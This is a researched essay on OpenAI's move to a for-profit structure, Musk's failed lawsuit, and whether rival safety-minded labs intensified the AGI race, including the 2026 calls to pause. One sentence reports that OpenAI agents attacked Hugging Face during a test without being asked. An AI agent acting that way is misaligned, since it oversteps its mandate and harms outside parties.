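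Microsoft's later investment tied it much more closely to OpenAI. It invested $13 billion in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026), more than Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost. In its March 2019 draft, OpenAI planned to focus on research and delay commercial products until it had built safe AGI, except for "non-distracting" sources of income. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020.

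OpenAI later decided that the cap was itself an obstacle to raising money. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, reported that in December 2024 it was considering a conventional company structure, with the nonprofit alongside it. The following April, lawyers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees objected in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). They argued that the plan would take control of AGI away from a charity. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to that end.

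In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In another court filing (OpenAI, 2026), the company's lawyers call the plan it disclosed in September 2025 "substantially different" from the first. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. The business is now a public benefit corporation, the same form that Musk had registered in 2017. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop the corporation from releasing a model.

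OpenAI removed the cap, so investors now own ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. To see what the Foundation gained and lost, suppose the old caps would have stopped all payments to investors and employees at a total of $1 trillion, an invented figure because OpenAI has not published the real one.

| Value to be shared out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
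|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $1.04 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares until the business is worth about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. The Foundation can also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up part of the difference. Still, OpenAI gave up most of the cap's protection in the case the cap was designed for, in which AGI creates enormous wealth for one company, in exchange for a large sum for the Foundation in the more ordinary case.

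### Musk's lawsuit

Musk declined a stake in the capped-profit company in 2019. When OpenAI announced the company, he asked only that Altman make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in it. In October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". He started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and first sued OpenAI in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

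Musk and xAI eventually made 26 claims. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed many of them before the trial. The central remaining claim was that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. When she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said it was "a toss-up" whether such a trust existed (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she found "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure (New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*) and let the case go to a jury.

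OpenAI had argued that Musk could not bring the claim. He had received an immediate tax deduction for giving his money to Y Combinator's charitable arm and to donor-advised funds, which are charities that take legal control of a donation at once and then pass it on, usually where the donor suggests. OpenAI's lawyers said that by giving this way he had given up any legal interest in what happened to the money. If that is right, a donor who uses this common method has to rely on a state's attorney general to hold the charity to its purpose.

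At the trial, which began in Oakland in late April 2026, Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". He argued that he had given $38 million to a nonprofit and that they had used it to build a business that made them rich. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he wanted both men removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised him it would stay a nonprofit, and that he was trying to damage a competitor. It also said it had spent his donations exactly as he intended, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026).

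The most damaging new evidence came from Brockman's private journal. The Republic quotes him writing in 2017 that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit". On 6 November, a few weeks after the talks with Musk broke down, he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

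OpenAI replied by publishing more of the journal. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever that October to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time. They never accepted, but OpenAI says they were considering it when Brockman wrote the passage about lying, and that he meant it would be dishonest to accept and then start a company anyway. This reading is plausible, and the fuller text supports it.

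Brockman thought in 2017 that turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be wrong, and would amount to stealing it from him. Within 16 months, he helped set up a company without Musk. By then Musk had resigned, he saw the announcement in advance, and the nonprofit controlled the new company. Whether these differences made the move acceptable depends partly on what Musk had been promised, and the founders' messages are ambiguous about that. OpenAI also rewrote its legal purpose in April 2020, replacing the words "open source" in its founding charter with "distribute".

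The jury never reached these questions. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously answered the first question on their form by finding that Musk had sued too late (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

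Timing mattered because the law gives people only a few years to sue. Musk's claims were in time only if the harm occurred after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He sent his "bait and switch" message after all of those dates, which would have helped him if the jury had believed he had no earlier reason to complain. But OpenAI could point out that Altman had sent him a full description of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and that Microsoft's investment became public that July. Musk's calm reply in 2019 was therefore some of the best evidence against him.

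The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise or abandoned its mission. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. The attorneys general could have taken the question to court, but they negotiated conditions with OpenAI in 2025 and let the restructuring go ahead.

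Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026 International Business Times Australia still reported only that he had vowed to appeal. The appeal it reported as under way was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. If Musk does appeal, the judges will probably consider only whether he sued in time.

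## Did founding new labs out of fear of a race make the race worse?

Founding new labs out of fear of a race probably did make the race worse. The best evidence comes from product releases, which companies brought forward in response to rivals' real or rumoured plans. It is much harder to tell whether the new labs also brought AGI closer, since faster chips, commercial interest and published research were already speeding up progress towards it.

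OpenAI's founders feared Google and DeepMind. In 2020 and 2021 a group that no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders left to start Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had fallen out with the same leaders, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. All of these founders thought they would build AGI more responsibly than the people they distrusted, and none set out to prevent it.

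### Why Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving, in a post that also celebrated its first commercial product. Altman wished "him and his co-founders all the best" and looked forward to working with them for years. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the farewell and asks whether anyone knows what the new project is. The project was Anthropic, which Amodei and his co-founders started in early 2021.

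Amodei gave his fullest explanation much later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that how risky AI is depends on the choices its builders make, so a careful company could make everyone's AI safer. Other companies could adopt its published safety methods, and they would have to match its responsible practices to compete for staff. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He wrote this after Anthropic had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2020. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft and said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

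Drawing on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* described a more personal dispute in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. Their story begins in early 2016, in a San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. On a visit there, Greg Brockman argued that the makers of AI should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it better to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know, and later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

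Amodei joined OpenAI that year. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff lost their jobs, which Amodei considered needlessly cruel. That autumn an adviser he had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money, by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered resigning.

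When Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, which Altman promised. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two that they could fire him. Over the next two years the Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said a senior executive had told him, but when Daniela called the executive into the room, she knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said so. In a written review, Brockman accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way. When Altman visited Amodei in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would report only to the board and could not work with Brockman.

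Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when these people spoke to the *Journal*, so each side had a reputation to protect. But the article makes it hard to tell how much of the split was due to concerns about safety and how much to disputes over power and credit. The two overlap, because people who think their leader has made them incompatible promises have reason to doubt his promises about a dangerous machine.

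The split was not between supporters of fast research and supporters of slow research. Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He planned to get ahead and use the lead to make the model safe before releasing it. Jared Kaplan, lead author on the scaling-law paper, and Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper, left with him.

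In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, hoped to improve the world by selling useful products. Public-good companies would do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a case of proliferation. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest flotation in history. Nobody can measure exactly how much of the company serves the market, but it is hard to believe that the share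 is only a quarter.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In an interview that April, he said he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which he accused of training their systems to be politically correct. He wanted to build an AI that sought the truth above all, and argued that it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe. This is a weak safety plan, since people often mistreat things they find interesting. According to OpenAI, Musk left the organization because he could not control it, and later sued to damage a competitor.

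Sutskever's mistrust of Altman went back at least to September 2017, when he and Brockman told Altman in a letter that they had not been able to "fully trust" his judgements, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two days later, Shivon Zilis reported that Altman admitted he had lost much of their trust. But when OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal in November 2023, the board cited his lack of candour, not haste or neglect of safety.

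Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, saying he was confident that it would build safe AGI, and Altman praised him. A month later he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence. They promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The promise reads as a criticism of OpenAI, though they did not name it. They also said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which is close to Amodei's plan for GPT-3.

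### How worry about AGI could speed it up

The first part of the argument is that warnings about AGI drew money and talent to building it. In a February 2023 post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced in full, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get its funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

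Altman had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like Altman for the human extinction he expected. But Altman was right about DeepMind, whose founders met Thiel partly through Yudkowsky, as The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also notes. Yudkowsky's influence on Altman himself is less clear. The published emails from 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky, but that year Altman thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of his blog posts about machine intelligence. Amodei and Karnofsky had also read the drafts.

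The second part is that each new lab gave the others a reason to hurry. Suppose a lab wants to test a model for six months, and each rival has a 20 per cent chance of releasing something similar in that time. With one rival, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody else goes first. With four rivals acting independently, the chance is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent.

The lab is now under more pressure to cut its tests short, even if all four rivals are as careful as it is.

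Fear can also make rivals look closer than they are. In a February 2016 message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a general intelligence would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Overestimating competitors may be sensible for one company, but if every lab does it, they all hurry to keep up with rivals who are less advanced than they think.

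The opposing view is that AGI research would have sped up anyway. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one person wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had made coordination harder, and that OpenAI had sped up progress. Another replied that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later if it was possible, so the only choice was whether anyone gave a warning first. But "sooner or later" covers a wide range of dates, and a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to people trying to make the technology safe.

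### What was already under way

Companies were competing for researchers before OpenAI existed. In December 2012 Google paid $44 million at auction for a tiny company belonging to Geoffrey Hinton and his two AlexNet co-authors, as Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers*. The other bidders were Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, so three of the four wanted deep learning mainly for their products. OpenAI later pushed the price of researchers up further when it raised its founding team's pay for fear of counter-offers from DeepMind.

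Figures for computing power also support both explanations. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, estimates that the compute used to train well-known systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The change came with deep learning, when DeepMind was tiny and OpenAI did not exist. But in late 2015 systems began to appear that took 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and AlphaGo was one of the first. General improvements in hardware and methods explain the main trend, while DeepMind's ambition and Google's money help to explain the larger systems.

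Google researchers had invented the transformer, and in October 2019 they published a language model, T5, with 11 billion weights, about seven times as many as GPT-2. They might have built it without OpenAI's example, though T5 came eight months after GPT-2. Somebody else would probably have trained a model as large as GPT-3 within a few years.

### Who hurried whom

Google was much slower to let the public use such models. It demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023. OpenAI was faster partly because it was watching its competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He added that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and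 make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Simon Willison quotes the email from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

Stability AI was a commercial start-up known for its free image generator, so this is evidence of ordinary competition more than of fear about AGI. OpenAI did not release another free language model until 2025.

A rumour about Anthropic had more effect. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told their staff to launch one within weeks, which led to ChatGPT. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022. It later said that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The decision gained little time, because the existence of a second lab was enough to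 make OpenAI hurry.

This is the clearest case of one safety-minded lab speeding up another, but the direct effect was probably small. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the public would probably have had a comparable chatbot within months anyway. The reaction to ChatGPT mattered more. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and Hao argues that until then no one in Silicon Valley, including Google, had been willing to spend unlimited sums on scaling up. If she is right, Anthropic's founding brought the boom forward by months, while OpenAI's may have brought it forward by years.

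### Did cautious labs change what others did?

The case for founding a careful lab depends on its influence on other labs, and there are examples of such influence. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind, already rivals, jointly published a method of learning from human preferences. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order suggests imitation, although governments were asking for such policies at the time. A policy is also easy to copy, and each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

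Amodei says this influence works partly through recruiting. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice only because they want a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

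Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies both to be safer and to race towards superintelligence. Since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the extra speed. Whether it is depends on how much influence a company loses by falling behind, which neither of them measures.

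In November 2023, OpenAI came the closest it has to keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival. After dismissing Altman, its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to Sutskever's later testimony. He said he had opposed the merger, and it did not happen.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of these labs began publicly asking for limits on their own competition. In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading labs would have to take part and find a credible way to prove it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

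Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. His two new reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that pacing had been a main topic there for weeks. Musk agreed too, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could at most keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

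Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis supported the plan, but the US and Chinese governments rejected it. Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments were now justifying their refusal to slow AGI development with the same fear of a rival that the labs' founders had used to justify building it.

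Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their dangers, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, speeding up the field before 2023 did little harm to safety research. But governments could have used the extra time to pass laws and train inspectors, and companies could have used it to negotiate, none of which required advanced models. Amodei now recommends voluntary standards partly because "passing laws can take time", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

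On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from building capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up some of the lost time.

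A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, and that pausing the training of their best models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that being more careful would not put a company at a disadvantage.

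They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a 25 per cent probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. At 50 per cent, the perplexity is 2. The measure is simple, but labs would have to test their models on the same text. Perplexity also doesn't capture the tools or later training that can make a model dangerous.

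These statements are good evidence that the leaders think competition limits how careful each of them can be. That supports the argument that adding labs made the race worse. The admission is awkward for founders of such labs, but they also had reasons to make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Limiting every lab's pace can protect the leader's position. Anthropic's delay came 11 days after its shares began trading, when a reputation for caution might please some investors and lost time might worry others.

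The companies' actions in the same months are less reassuring. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month (Mowshowitz, *AI #194*), and OpenAI released two new models later in the month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The companies could be in a race that none of them can leave on its own, or they could simply want to sell more.

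### What could separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would be internal records, such as emails from Google and Anthropic like those from Musk's lawsuit. They could show how often each company changed a launch date or enlarged a training run because of another lab, rather than because of customers or cheaper chips. Researchers could also compare how fast compute grew for language models and for a field the AGI labs mostly ignored, such as ad ranking. If the rates were similar, hardware and commerce probably explain most of the growth.

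The agreements proposed in 2026 could be a better test, if the labs keep to them. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had slowed down, and OpenAI then slowed down too, that would suggest that fear of each other had kept both moving faster than they wanted. If OpenAI used the six weeks to get ahead, or if every lab kept speeding up after evaluators had confirmed its rivals' restraint, the pressure to move fast would more likely come from customers, investors and the wish to win.

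Safe Superintelligence is a useful case because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. It could not take customers from anyone, so if rivals reacted to it, they were worried about its research or wanted its staff. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, after Sutskever refused, hired his co-founder Daniel Gross.
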